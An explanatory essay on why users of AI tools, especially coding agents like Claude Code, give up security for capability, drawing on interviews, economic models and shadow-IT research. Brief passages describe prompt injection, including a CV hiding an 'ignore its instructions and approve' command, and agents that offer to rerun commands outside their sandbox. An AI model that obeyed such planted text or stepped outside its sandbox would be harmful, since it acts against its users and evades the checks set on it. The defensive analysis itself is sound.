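# When users trade security for capability in choosing AI tools

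## What is traded, and how the trade can be observed

Users of artificial intelligence (AI) tools can often choose between more and less protected ways of working. An employee can use the chatbot that the company has approved or a more capable one that it has not approved. A programmer can let an AI system run commands on a laptop freely or require it to ask permission each time. The less protected option often offers more capability, meaning what a tool can do for its user and how long it can work without interruption. It also carries more security risk, meaning the chance that using the tool exposes data, accounts or systems to theft, damage or unwanted actions. Anyone who leaves the safety of these tools to users relies on how they make this choice and whether they know what they are giving up.

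*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners about such choices. One of them, P17, is a senior practitioner at a large company in the Netherlands who works with an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as running commands or sending messages. Before many actions, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny that action. For P17 this defeats the point of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". So P17 sometimes goes straight to bypass mode, which developers also call "YOLO mode", where the agent acts without permission prompts. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the option that turns this mode on is called "--dangerously-skip-permissions".

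The interviews took place between June and August 2026, and the choice has changed since. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file change and every command (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Developers on those plans no longer have to choose between constant approval prompts and no check at all.

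P17 appears to have traded security for capability, but whether they did depends on what they knew, what alternatives were available and why they turned the prompts off.

### Three decisions

Users can give up security when they choose a model or product, when they decide whether to break an employer's rule by using it, and when they set what it is allowed to access.

Products differ in how much they let an AI system do before anyone intervenes. The essay *Dangerously Skip Permissions* compares Claude Code with OpenClaw, another popular agent. The two have similar internals, but Claude Code is by default far more conservative about the code it runs. Security also depends on where the model runs. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. A company that runs one on its own machines sends no text to an outside provider. Renting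 the same model from an unfamiliar host removes that protection, so it is hard to judge security just from knowing that a model is open-weight.

Breaking an employer's rule is a separate matter from trading security for capability. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work without the employer's approval. It is a form of shadow IT, an older term for using any software, device or service for work without approval. A related practice is "bring your own device" (BYOD), the use of a personal phone or computer for work, which many employers allow. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) lists productivity pressure, gaps in what the approved tools can do, and unclear guidance among the usual causes. Unclear guidance makes it hard to count shadow AI as a deliberate trade, since a worker who does not know the rule has not decided to break it. An unapproved tool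 is also not necessarily less secure than an approved one. But the employer reliably loses the ability to see how the tool was used, because nobody logs or audits the use.

Users may also trade security for access. Claude Code users who tire of prompts can run the agent in a sandbox, which limits the files and networks it can reach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this as safe but laborious: each new capability must be configured, and work that requires the network breaks the isolation. Bypass mode needs no upkeep but gives no protection. Auto mode falls between the two and lets some dangerous actions through. People who switch to bypass mode may want a more autonomous agent, or they may just not want to maintain a sandbox, and an observer can't tell which from the setting alone.

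Organisations face the same decision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six national cyber agencies wrote together, describes a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments.

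Choosing a product often also determines what it can access, because the default settings apply unless the user changes them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six coding agents. Two had a sandbox on by default, though both offered to rerun a failed command outside it. Three others, including Claude Code, had a sandbox that was off until the user turned it on, and the sixth had no sandbox.

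### The risks, and why protection can cost capability

Most AI tools run on a provider's servers, so the provider receives whatever a user types and whatever an agent reads from the user's files. It may store this material or train on it. The system may also later reveal the material to someone else. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, calls this sensitive information disclosure. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, it typically starts when users enter confidential data by accident. Because these users don't choose to give up security, their loss is hardly a trade.

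Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI reads, so that it acts against its user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains invisible text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Databases once suffered from a similar attack, which programmers fixed by keeping commands and data strictly apart. A language model receives both in one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks the problem may never be fully fixed.

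The remaining option is to limit what the model can do after it has read something untrusted. David C recommends a rule from a social media discussion, under which a model that processes text from some party should have only that party's privileges. An agent that reads email from strangers could then do only what a stranger may do. The news site The Record reported that this would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", a drawback the rule's author conceded. This conflict between security and capability comes from how the technology works, so a better settings menu would not remove it.

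Excessive permissions are access beyond what the task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate mentions a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only one person's. Such permissions can lead to harm even without an attacker. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program's code) from a shared server. Permissions limit the damage that an attack or a mistake can do, so bypass mode is much less risky in an empty test environment than on a laptop full of company passwords.

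Insecure output is a different problem, because the danger lies in what the tool produces. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) gives coding agents tasks that describe only what a program should do, then runs hidden tests of both function and security. Most of the code works, but even the strongest of six agents produced code that both worked and was secure in only about a quarter of the tasks. No prompt warns users that the code is insecure, and they have little reason to check a program that works.

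### Security is not the same as privacy

Many of the studies that put a price on protection measure only privacy, and their results do not automatically apply to security. *Relationship Between Cybersecurity and Privacy*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines security as protection against unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. Privacy concerns the risks to individuals from the processing of data about them, which can arise even when every step is authorised and every system works as intended. NIST (2020) lists embarrassment, discrimination, economic loss and physical harm among the possible results.

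Privacy and security problems can overlap, as when a thief steals customer records, but either can occur without the other. A chatbot provider that trains its models on users' conversations, as its terms permit, may create a privacy problem without any break-in. If an agent follows a hidden instruction and deletes a folder of source code, that is a security failure involving no personal data. Knowing that someone would pay a few dollars a month to keep conversations out of training data is therefore almost no help in estimating what they would pay to stop an agent from deleting their files.

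### When a choice is a knowing trade

Four things must hold before a risky choice counts as a knowing trade of security for capability:

- The user knew of the risk. A known risk is one that somebody has told the user about or that the user can describe, as opposed to one that merely exists.
- A safer option was available.
- The safer option was less capable.
- The user chose the riskier one for that reason.

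In *Living dangerously with Claude*, the software developer Willison (2025) describes something close to a textbook case of this trade. Willison coined the term "prompt injection", so he clearly knew the risk. He also had safer options, including Claude Code's ordinary prompts and a sandbox feature that Anthropic had released that same week. He said explicitly that these options did less, writing that the default demands constant attention while bypass mode "feels like a completely different product". In one case the agent worked for 40 minutes on a tricky installation while Willison had breakfast.

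All four conditions hold, yet Willison gave up less security than the name of the setting suggests. The installation ran in a fresh, isolated container, most of Willison's code is public anyway, and the talk ended with the advice to live dangerously "in a sandbox". In a log that recorded only "bypass mode on", Willison would look the same as someone who had taken none of these precautions.

People can also know about a risk and think it is small. The forum post *--dangerously-skip-permissions* observes that some people who focus on AI safety let coding agents run completely unrestricted, and it considers the defence that today's agents are "not dangerous yet". A person who reasons this way is still making the trade knowingly, but believes, rightly or wrongly, that they are giving up little security.

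Several other explanations can produce the same behaviour.

Ignorance is the simplest explanation, and reading the prompt carefully does not always remove it. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that asks to run a routine command to build a program. The project contains a malicious component, which uses the build to read the user's login key and alter the machine's configuration. The prompt shows only the command, which looks harmless. A user who approves it may know that agents can be dangerous in general without knowing that this action is. General knowledge of the danger is enough to make switching on bypass mode a knowing decision, but not to make each separate approval one.

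Inattentive users, unlike ignorant ones, have the knowledge but do not apply it. The user study *Are You Sure?* (2026) attributes missed warnings to absorption in the task at hand. People also pay less attention as they answer many similar permission prompts, which is called approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Turning prompts off because of fatigue is harder to classify. It is a trade if the user understands what the prompts were for and wants to work without interruption. But to a user who had long since stopped reading them, the prompts may have seemed to protect nothing, so the user may not have felt they were giving anything up.

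Sometimes users have no safer option, or none that can do the task. An employer may forbid public chatbots and offer nothing in their place. A sandbox may be available but block the tests a programmer needs to run, a complaint that Zhong and colleagues found in public reports. The date of a study also matters, because a Claude Code user who chose bypass mode in 2025 did not have auto mode as an alternative.

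Price can also make users seem to prefer capability. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that cost and usage limits affected how most of them used their tools. Protections can cost money too, as with the automated check in Claude Code, which uses some extra computation that Anthropic charged Pro, Max and Team users for until August 2026.

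Finally, the harm may fall on someone other than the person choosing, which economists call an externality. An employee who pastes a client's contract into an unapproved chatbot saves an hour, while the client bears most of the risk. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that flaws in AI-written code could spread across many projects, whose users had no say in how the code was written. People can knowingly choose to risk other people's data, but that choice does not show how much they value their own.

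### What each kind of evidence can establish

Economists distinguish between stated preference, which is what people say they would choose in a survey or hypothetical choice, and revealed preference, which is what their actual choices imply they value, given what they knew and the options they had. Those two conditions matter a lot for AI tools, because users often know little and the options change every few months.

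| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Which risks people say they know, and the reasons they give | Whether they act as they say |
| Choice experiment | How much money or capability people would give up for protection when they can see both options | Whether they would do so in real work |
| Usage record | What people do, and how often | What they knew, noticed or could have chosen |
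| Controlled experiment | Whether a change, such as a warning or a new default, alters behaviour | Whether people act the same when their own files are at stake |
| Adoption case | Whether use of a product continued after a public warning | Whether the people who used it had heard the warning |

Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people know, but they depend on who answers and how honestly. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203, after removing duplicates, implausibly fast answers and a few that identified themselves as bots. They caution that their figures reflect what developers believe they do. Shadow AI is even harder to survey, since an honest answer may admit to breaking a rule. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues argue that logs, surveys and incident data cannot capture it on their own, and interviewed senior staff instead, though an executive may not know what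 people further down are doing.

Choice experiments come closest to testing all four conditions together, because the researcher states the risk and supplies the safer option. The researcher typically asks people to choose between two imaginary products that differ in price, features and protection, and uses many such choices to estimate willingness to pay, the price difference that would exactly offset a feature. If someone is indifferent between a protected tool at $25 a month and an otherwise identical unprotected one at $20, the protection is worth $5 a month to them. The weakness is that participants have no files at risk and no deadline to meet.

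Usage records capture real work, including what developers permit their coding agents to do, but not the reasons for it. They can also be misleading when a default changes, because a session that began in auto mode after August 2026 may not reflect a decision by the user. The sessions studied may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic's comparison of harm in manually approved and auto mode sessions used only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data.

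Controlled experiments can distinguish inattention from preference. In one that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers did coding work in a purpose-built environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers gained almost nothing by approving it, so those who did were probably not making a deliberate trade. But the testers were not working on their own code, and a careless click had no consequences for them.

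Adoption cases use data on whole populations, such as downloads of an AI model before and after a government warns against it. They concern real products and public warnings, and the numbers are often large. They are also the easiest to read too much into, because downloads can rise after a warning even if everyone who heard it stopped using the product, as long as enough people who never heard it start.

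## Why a user might accept a known risk: economic and behavioural models

A user who knows that a tool is risky can still have good reason to use it. Economists treat the decision as a comparison between what the user gains and what the user can expect to lose. In the simplest version, a person accepts the riskier tool if

capability gain > p × L × s

Here p is the probability that using the tool leads to a breach, L is the loss if that happens, and s is the share of the loss that falls on the person choosing. The gain likewise includes only the benefit to that person. If the safer tool also carries some risk, p is the difference between the two probabilities. Two people who agree on every fact about a tool can still choose differently if they would bear different shares of the loss.

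### One tool, two correct answers

Suppose an unapproved AI agent saves a firm $2,500 a year, and the employee who uses it feels $500 of this as shorter hours. A breach would cost $500,000. The employee would bear 1% of that, the firm 60%, and outsiders such as clients the remaining 39%. (All of these figures are invented.)

| | Yearly gain | Expected loss if p = 1% | Expected loss if p = 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
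| Employee | $500 | $50 | $30 |
| Firm | $2,500 | $3,000 | $1,800 |
| Everyone together | $2,500 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

At a 1% yearly chance of a breach, the employee expects a large net benefit from the agent and uses it, while the firm would rather ban it. Neither has made a mistake. If better safeguards reduce the chance to 0.6%, the firm is willing to approve the agent too. But the total expected loss is still $3,000, which is more than the agent saves, and $1,170 of it falls on outsiders who had no say in the decision.

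The employee would keep using the agent until the chance of a breach reached 10% a year. The firm's limit is about 0.83%, and the limit for everyone taken together is 0.5%. The firm and its employee therefore disagree about risks between about 0.83% and 10%, but both accept risks between 0.5% and about 0.83%, at their clients' expense. Getting rid of all shadow AI would settle the firm's disagreement with its staff, but the firm might still be taking too much risk with its clients' data.

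An employer can try to limit the risks staff take by making them bear more of the loss. Liu, Wang and Camp, in *Mitigating Inadvertent Insider Threats with Incentives*, propose a "risk budget" that gives employees a reason to keep to the level of risk their organisation has set. Threats of punishment are less reliable, because firms rarely carry them out. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, mention a company that publicly threatens instant dismissal for breaking any of its main security rules, but would have to dismiss half its workforce every month if it enforced this.

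The rule also treats the gain and the loss as separate quantities. This is doubtful for AI agents, since access to more files and systems tends to raise both. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models this link. In the model, a firm decides how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. More capable systems produce more, but the firm also gives them more authority, so a breach does more damage. Choi presents this as an assumption about firms with immature access controls, which could break the link between capability and authority by giving each system only the access its task requires.

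In this model, θ is the AI's capability, λ is the severity of a breach and μ is the firm's readiness to use AI. If λθ is above 1 and the firm chooses its best level of security spending, its best level of deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). With λ and μ both set at 4, for example, deployment falls from 2 to 1 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 2 only when capability reaches 9. A firm that faces heavy losses may therefore respond to a better AI by using less of it. An employee who bears 1% of the loss faces a much smaller λ, and if it is below 1, better AI always leads to more use. Under this model, disagreement between firms and their staff should grow as agents improve, at least for a while and where access controls are weak.

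### When the advice costs more than the attack

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Microsoft researcher Herley (2009) used similar arithmetic to argue that people who ignore security advice are usually behaving rationally. Advice is worth following only if the burden it imposes, mostly time, is less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the yearly chance of becoming a victim and H is the harm to a victim. Everyone who follows the advice bears this burden, but only the few who would otherwise have become victims benefit.

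If an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up, the average user loses six minutes a year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would save time overall only if following it took each user less than 0.98 seconds a day.

Herley's main real-world example was phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Herley put direct US losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. At the minimum wage, that justifies about 2.6 minutes of effort a year. Victims also lose time, but not enough to justify much more effort. If phishing catches 0.37% of users a year and each spends 10 hours sorting it out, the average user loses 2.22 minutes. Inspecting web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as that. Most users did not stand to lose the money either, so s in the p × L ×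 s rule was close to zero. US banks generally refunded losses, and federal rules capped a customer's liability at $50 for losses reported within two days.

The same calculation applies to permission prompts. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that a developer answers 60 prompts a day at five seconds each, and that the kind of accident they guard against would take 40 hours to repair. Answering the prompts takes about 21 hours over 250 working days, so they save time only if they prevent at least one such accident roughly every two years. They would not be worth the time in an empty test environment, but they could be well worth it on a laptop full of company passwords.

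On Herley's account, more information about a danger makes people more careful only if they learn that the probability of harm, p, or the size of the harm, H, is larger than they thought. Accurate figures could make them less careful if they had overestimated the risk. Making protection quicker or making users bear more of the loss should work better.

This argument can explain almost anything, because whenever a user ignores a warning, one can suppose that the true risk was low. Herley concedes that for most attacks nobody knew how many users fell victim. A fair test requires telling people the odds. Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) did this in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, using a simulated bank account that held up to $5 of real money. They told participants their chance of being "hacked" and losing all of it, which was 1%, 20% or 50%. They then offered two-factor authentication,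 here an extra login code sent by text message, and said whether it would prevent 50% or 90% of hacks. They compared the money the codes could be expected to save with the value of the time spent using them.

In the first round, 48% of participants made the choice that paid best, and 58% did in the second, not much better than chance. Some errors were overly cautious. At the lowest risk, the codes were never worth the trouble, yet only 33% of participants turned them down. People also tended to repeat their first choice, which predicted their second better than the stated risk did.

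The rational model still has some support, because participants got closer to it with practice. Judging from the figures, use of the codes in the first round was about the same at the lowest risk (67%) as at the highest (63%), but in the second round it was 54% at the lowest and 75% at the highest. However, these participants had just learned how long the codes took, and they always knew the odds. Users of AI agents learn very quickly how much time and effort prompts take, but may never learn the odds of a breach.

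Another problem is that Herley reasons from averages, while some users face much more risk than others. Redmiles and colleagues worked through a hypothetical case in which a quarter of the workers on an online job platform have weak passwords and a 20% yearly chance of being hacked, and the rest have a 1% chance. Making everyone use codes would cost $126 more than it saved per 1,000 workers. Limiting codes to the workers for whom they paid off would produce a net gain of $96. The risk figures are arbitrary, as the researchers say, but Herley also recommends aiming advice at the people most at risk.

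### When buyers cannot see security

Herley's users know roughly what they are turning down, but buyers in many markets don't, and they may also have little reason to care. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology, and that problems are likely whenever the party who could protect a system does not suffer when it fails.

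When a customer in the US disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, who found it almost impossible to meet. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually faced widespread fraud. US banks spent less on security and had much less fraud.

Incentives are weaker still when the victims are strangers. Anderson cites economist Hal Varian's remark that people might happily spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves, but not even $1 to stop attackers using their computers against Amazon or Microsoft. Anderson and Moore compare the problem to air pollution. Strangers' choices can also raise a user's own p. In a model by Kunreuther and Heal, which *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies to AI agents, one party's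 weak protection increases its neighbours' risk. When everyone decides separately, they invest less in security than is best for the group.

In his other argument, Anderson uses the "market for lemons" from the economist George Akerlof. Imagine 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, the lemons, worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons come to market. Once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000.

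The same can happen with security. A secure AI agent may cost more to build or do less than an insecure one. If buyers can't tell them apart, they won't pay extra for the secure agent, and its maker has little reason to keep offering it. Users then end up with capable, insecure tools even if all of them would have paid for protection, so their purchases are not evidence of how much they value it.

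Here, unlike in Herley's account, credible information alone could change behaviour a great deal, provided that buyers bear enough of the loss to care. But it is difficult to make the information credible. Anderson compares two schemes for certifying secure products. Under the US government's Orange Book, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor paid for the evaluation and could look for the most lenient laboratory.

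*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau et al., 2026) tested how people respond to hidden quality in AI systems. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were low-quality "lemons". Some participants saw no information about quality, while others saw each system's accuracy score. The score was an incomplete guide, but it helped people avoid lemons enough that it could offset a doubling in their number, though it did not make people delegate more often. Another group saw full information and avoided the lemons, yet delegated only about 58% of the time to systems that were right 90% of the time.

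So information helped people choose a better AI, but it did not determine whether they would use one. The study concerned accuracy rather than security, and users found out after each round how well they had chosen, whereas someone who picks an insecure agent may learn nothing until a breach. The researchers also fixed the number of lemons, so they could not observe good sellers being driven out.

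A more basic objection to Anderson is that sellers may not know how secure their products are either. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that security is instead a "market for silver bullets", in which both buyers and sellers are guessing. It cites a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. This objection affects the remedy more than the diagnosis, because buyers who cannot recognise security will not pay for it, whether or not sellers can recognise it. But requiring sellers to disclose what they know achieves little if they know nothing, so someone would first have to test the products.

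### A limited budget for compliance

The models so far treat each decision separately. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) suggests that employees have a limited budget of effort for security as a whole. Each rule uses up some of that budget, and when it runs out, they stop complying. The paper draws on interviews with 17 employees at two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules.

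Sasse notes in *Designing for the Human Element in Security* that how burdensome a rule feels matters more than its measurable burden, and that the burden builds up from one task to the next. It includes mental effort, delays to the main job and the trouble of restarting that job after an interruption. One employee, for example, spent 30 minutes a day logging in and two hours a month updating passwords. That person may have little patience left for an AI agent's permission prompts, even if each one is sensible.

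Under this model, an unrelated chore affects whether people comply. Employees could become more careful with AI agents if their employer abolished a pointless password rule, even though nothing about the agents had changed. A worthwhile new protection could make them less secure overall if it led them to neglect a more valuable one. The formula p × L × s predicts neither effect. Information alone should do little for someone whose budget is used up, and compulsory training might itself draw on that budget.

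Kirlappos and colleagues conducted 126 interviews at an energy company to learn why employees broke rules, then surveyed 1,256 employees. One question described a team with a deadline approaching, some of whose members could not open the files they needed and would have to wait about a week for access. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the restricted archive to everyone on the team, and those who chose it rated its severity at 4 out of 5. They seem to have accepted a known risk to get work done, at least in a hypothetical case.

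The interviews showed that effort was only one reason employees didn't comply. Some would not have complied however much effort they were willing to make, either because they misunderstood the risk or because they had no means of complying. For instance, some thought that nobody could recover deleted files from a lost USB drive, and others had company-issued encrypted drives that were too small for their files.

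A harder problem for the model is that nobody can observe the budget, so either outcome fits: an employee who complies must have had some left, and one who doesn't must have run out. Sasse described laboratory work on measuring perceived effort as still under way. Researchers can test the idea without knowing the budget's size by adding or removing an unrelated security task and seeing whether compliance with the others changes. Interviews cannot provide this test, because people explaining why they broke a rule have an incentive to blame their workload.

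### Effort today, losses later

Some people intend to protect themselves but never get around to it. In *A Promise Is A Promise*, Frik, Malkin and colleagues define present bias as a tendency to discount future risks and gains in favour of immediate gratification. Present bias is also a common explanation for the gap between people's concern about privacy and what they do about it.

Suppose that setting up a sandbox for an agent takes effort worth $50 to a developer and would save $80 in expected losses over the coming year, so it is worth doing. A present-biased developer might count everything in the future at half its value. Today, the $50 of effort outweighs $40 of savings, so the developer puts it off. Doing it next week seems worthwhile, because the effort then also counts at half, as $25 against nearly $40 of savings. But when next week arrives, the effort is immediate again, so the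 developer makes the same calculation and can keep putting it off indefinitely.

A user who rejects protection for Herley's reasons will reject it whether it starts today or next week, but a present-biased user will agree to it in advance and may even welcome being held to that promise. More information about the risk won't help the present-biased user much, since they already think the protection is worthwhile. Protection that is on by default would help, because the user then has nothing to postpone.

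*Protect Me Tomorrow*, by Peer, Frik and colleagues, provides some experimental support for this. In a series of online experiments, they asked people whether they would change a compromised password. Offering the option of doing it later increased the share who were willing to do it at all. But people who choose to wait may be sensibly avoiding a bad moment or may be procrastinating, and only a record of who went on to change the password can distinguish the two.

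The strength of present bias is also hard to estimate. Sognen, Szekeres and Snekkenes (2024), who apply the idea to security decisions in organisations, note that the same person discounts the future at different rates in different contexts. Researchers therefore cannot measure someone's impatience about money and assume it holds for security. With AI agents, there may also be no delay to discount, since an agent can delete a folder seconds after the user approves the command. Present bias is a better explanation when a precaution takes effort now and the harm would come much later, as when a developer puts off restricting an agent's access and someone steals the data months afterwards.

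### Thinking the risk applies to others

A person can accept that 1% of users suffer a breach each year and still put their own chance at 0.1%. In the worked example above, a manager who put the firm's chance at 0.1% would expect to lose $300 a year instead of $3,000, and would approve the agent. General warnings should have little effect on such people, because they agree with the warning but think it applies to other people. Evidence about their own files or accounts should have more effect.

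Kirlappos and colleagues found signs of this reasoning among employees who shared passwords or used unencrypted USB drives. The employees' explanations reflected the thought that they had done it many times and nothing bad had happened. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not ask employees to compare their own risk with anyone else's.

Some people who think they are safer than average are right. Willison, who ran an unrestricted agent in an isolated container, had good grounds for expecting less harm than most users of bypass mode. It is therefore hard to tell optimism from good judgement in a single user. Researchers can still detect optimism in a group by checking whether members' estimates of their own risk average out below the group's actual rate. The over-cautious participants in Redmiles and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence against optimism, because a random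 draw decided who lost money and so nobody had a reason to feel exempt.

Herley would interpret the employees' good record differently. He would argue that if most people ignore a piece of advice and come to no harm, that suggests they have judged the risk correctly. This inference is reasonable for frequent, small losses, which people experience often enough to learn from, but much weaker for rare, large ones. With a 1% yearly chance of losing $500,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a year, yet about 90% of users would go a decade without a breach. Nearly all of them would conclude that the risk was small, and their experience would have been the same if the potential loss had been ten times as large.

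## Earlier evidence from unapproved software, personal devices and cloud services

Long before AI tools reached the office, workers were deciding whether to use unapproved technology, including software, personal phones and computers, and cloud services, which store a firm's data or run its programs on another company's machines. Research on these technologies can help show whether people avoid a useful tool when they see a security risk in it. But most of this research consists of interviews and one-off surveys, which can show that two things go together but not that one causes the other.

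### What employees adopt, and why

Estimates of how common shadow IT is differ widely. *Shadow IT* (Haag and Eckhardt, 2017) cites a figure of 80% of end users. A more recent review of 67 studies, *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post Pandemic Digital Workplace*, gives 41% for 2022 and a projection of 75% for 2027. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) attributes the same two numbers to a prediction by the research firm Gartner about employees who "acquire, modify or create technology outside IT's visibility". These figures probably measure different things, so comparing them is weak evidence of whether shadow IT is growing.

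Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, analysed an organisation's database of unapproved software. Such records don't depend on what employees admit, but they leave out employees' reasons for using the software.

For their case study *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 450 employees in April and May 2023 at the Dutch branch of a large professional services firm, where consultants handle sensitive client data every day. They asked which technology people used from outside the firm's own set of tools, and then interviewed 32 employees.

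| Type of technology | For client projects | For general work | For personal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-installed applications | 64% | 46% | 52% |
| Cloud services | 28% | 19% | 48% |
| Home-made tools, such as spreadsheets | 20% | 12% | 10% |

Some of this was within the rules. The firm's policy implicitly allowed outside tools for private tasks, and staff could install extra software for work if they typed in a justification.

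In the interviews, 10 of the 32 employees said they needed a function that the approved tools lacked. Eight mentioned habit, five wanted to get around an obstacle, and four used what a client required. Staff also stored work files on services such as Dropbox and Google Drive, even though the firm had good cloud storage of its own. The researchers suspect that they did this out of habit, carrying over what they used at home.

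Employees could take the safer route of asking the firm to approve a tool, but they rarely did. One manager did not know who the IT department was and expected asking to take time. The manager also saw asking as a risk, because the answer might be "no" and the client's work would still need doing.

Similar reasons come up throughout the older literature. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 works published between 2000 and 2018. Shortcomings of official systems and poor understanding between the IT department and the rest of the business each appeared as a cause in 41% of them. Employees' motivation and the behaviour of their peers appeared in 30%, and the slowness of the IT department in 21%.

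These percentages are shares of papers, so they don't measure how much each cause matters. Only five of the 107 works were experiments, while 45 were case or interview studies. The literature is good evidence that workers give these reasons, but much weaker evidence that they would return to the official system if it were fixed.

A useful official tool may not keep employees from using unapproved ones. The review by Klotz and colleagues cites a study in which people who used unapproved systems found the mandatory system just as useful as other users did. This makes sense if users compare the two tools, because an employee can be satisfied with the official tool and still switch to a better one. An official tool that never changes will also look worse each time its rivals improve.

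Unapproved tools may also help people work better. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Are Shadow System Users the Better IS Users* (Haag, Eckhardt and Bozoyan, 2015), participants who used shadow systems performed significantly better than those who did not. But the shadow system users were also more intrinsically motivated and might have done better with any tool. To measure the benefit of the tool itself, researchers would have to assign it at random.

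### Fear of a breach, fear of punishment

The Dutch employees were more likely to know the risks than their firm's rules. When interviewers asked about risks, 23 of the 32 described data leaks, 14 malware and 10 unauthorised access. Only 15 were familiar with the relevant policy, and six could say what shadow IT was. Klotz and colleagues cite another study in which 80% of employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so.

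Van Acken and colleagues describe an "awareness-action gap", meaning that people did not always act on the risks they recognised. One interviewee admitted to having a good idea of the right behaviour but not always following it. The researchers could not measure how large this gap is, because the survey was anonymous and they could not match anyone's answers about use with their answers about risk. The employees who worried most about leaks may have used the fewest outside tools.

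Larger studies of compliance with security policies do measure both in the same people. *Seeing the forest and the trees*, a meta-analysis by Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy, pools the results of 25 such studies into average effects. The effects in this table are roughly like correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| What the employee believes | All studies | General security policies | Specific policies, such as virus scanning |
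|---|---|---|---|
| People who matter to them expect compliance | 0.536 | 0.631 | 0.198 |
| The threat is serious | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.311 |
| Complying is a burden | −0.331 | −0.317 | −0.371 |
| The organisation's systems are vulnerable | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.062 |
| Punishment would be severe | 0.111 | 0.286 | 0.044 |

If these figures are read as correlations, beliefs about other people's expectations account for about 29% of the variation in compliance, and beliefs about vulnerability account for about 3%. Perceived usefulness (0.424) and the certainty of detection (0.411) also had stronger links with compliance than vulnerability or the severity of punishment did. The links with vulnerability and the severity of punishment almost disappear for specific policies, which would include a rule against one type of software.

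The weak link with vulnerability doesn't prove that people ignore risk. If nearly everyone at a firm thinks its systems are about equally vulnerable, that belief can't explain much of the difference between them, even if a large change in the belief would change what everyone did. Most of the studies measured intentions. Only five covered actual compliance, using statements such as "I comply with the policy", which people who break the policy may still agree with. The meta-analysis also left out studies of misuse and rule-breaking, so it covers shadow IT only indirectly.

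Research on shadow IT itself supports the same conclusion, with some exceptions. *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, a survey of people recruited mainly through LinkedIn, found that respondents were more willing to use unapproved tools if they expected the tools to improve performance, found them easy to use, or felt that others approved. Sanctions had no influence on their willingness. By contrast, Trang and Brendel (2019) combined studies of deterrence and found that sanctions do affect deviant behaviour overall, although the effect depends on the context.

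Context also seems to affect how people respond to breach risk. *Shadow IT Behavior of Financial Executives in Germany and Italy* examined how executives responded to the severity of sanctions and the risk of a breach. The Italians acted as the researchers predicted. Among the Germans, a "self-service" culture outweighed both security awareness and a strong policy. The researchers link this culture to the executives' growing confidence in their IT skills. Still, the results suggest that a higher likelihood of a breach may reduce the use of shadow IT, which fits the p × L × s rule better than the idea that workers don't care about security at all.

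Colleagues can also draw people into using a tool they don't particularly need. Haag and Eckhardt give the example of a worker who joins a WhatsApp group because the rest of the team uses it. Nothing is wrong with the official messaging system, and the worker may prefer it. Improving the official system would not help in this case, but persuading the whole team to switch to it might.

### How workers justify it

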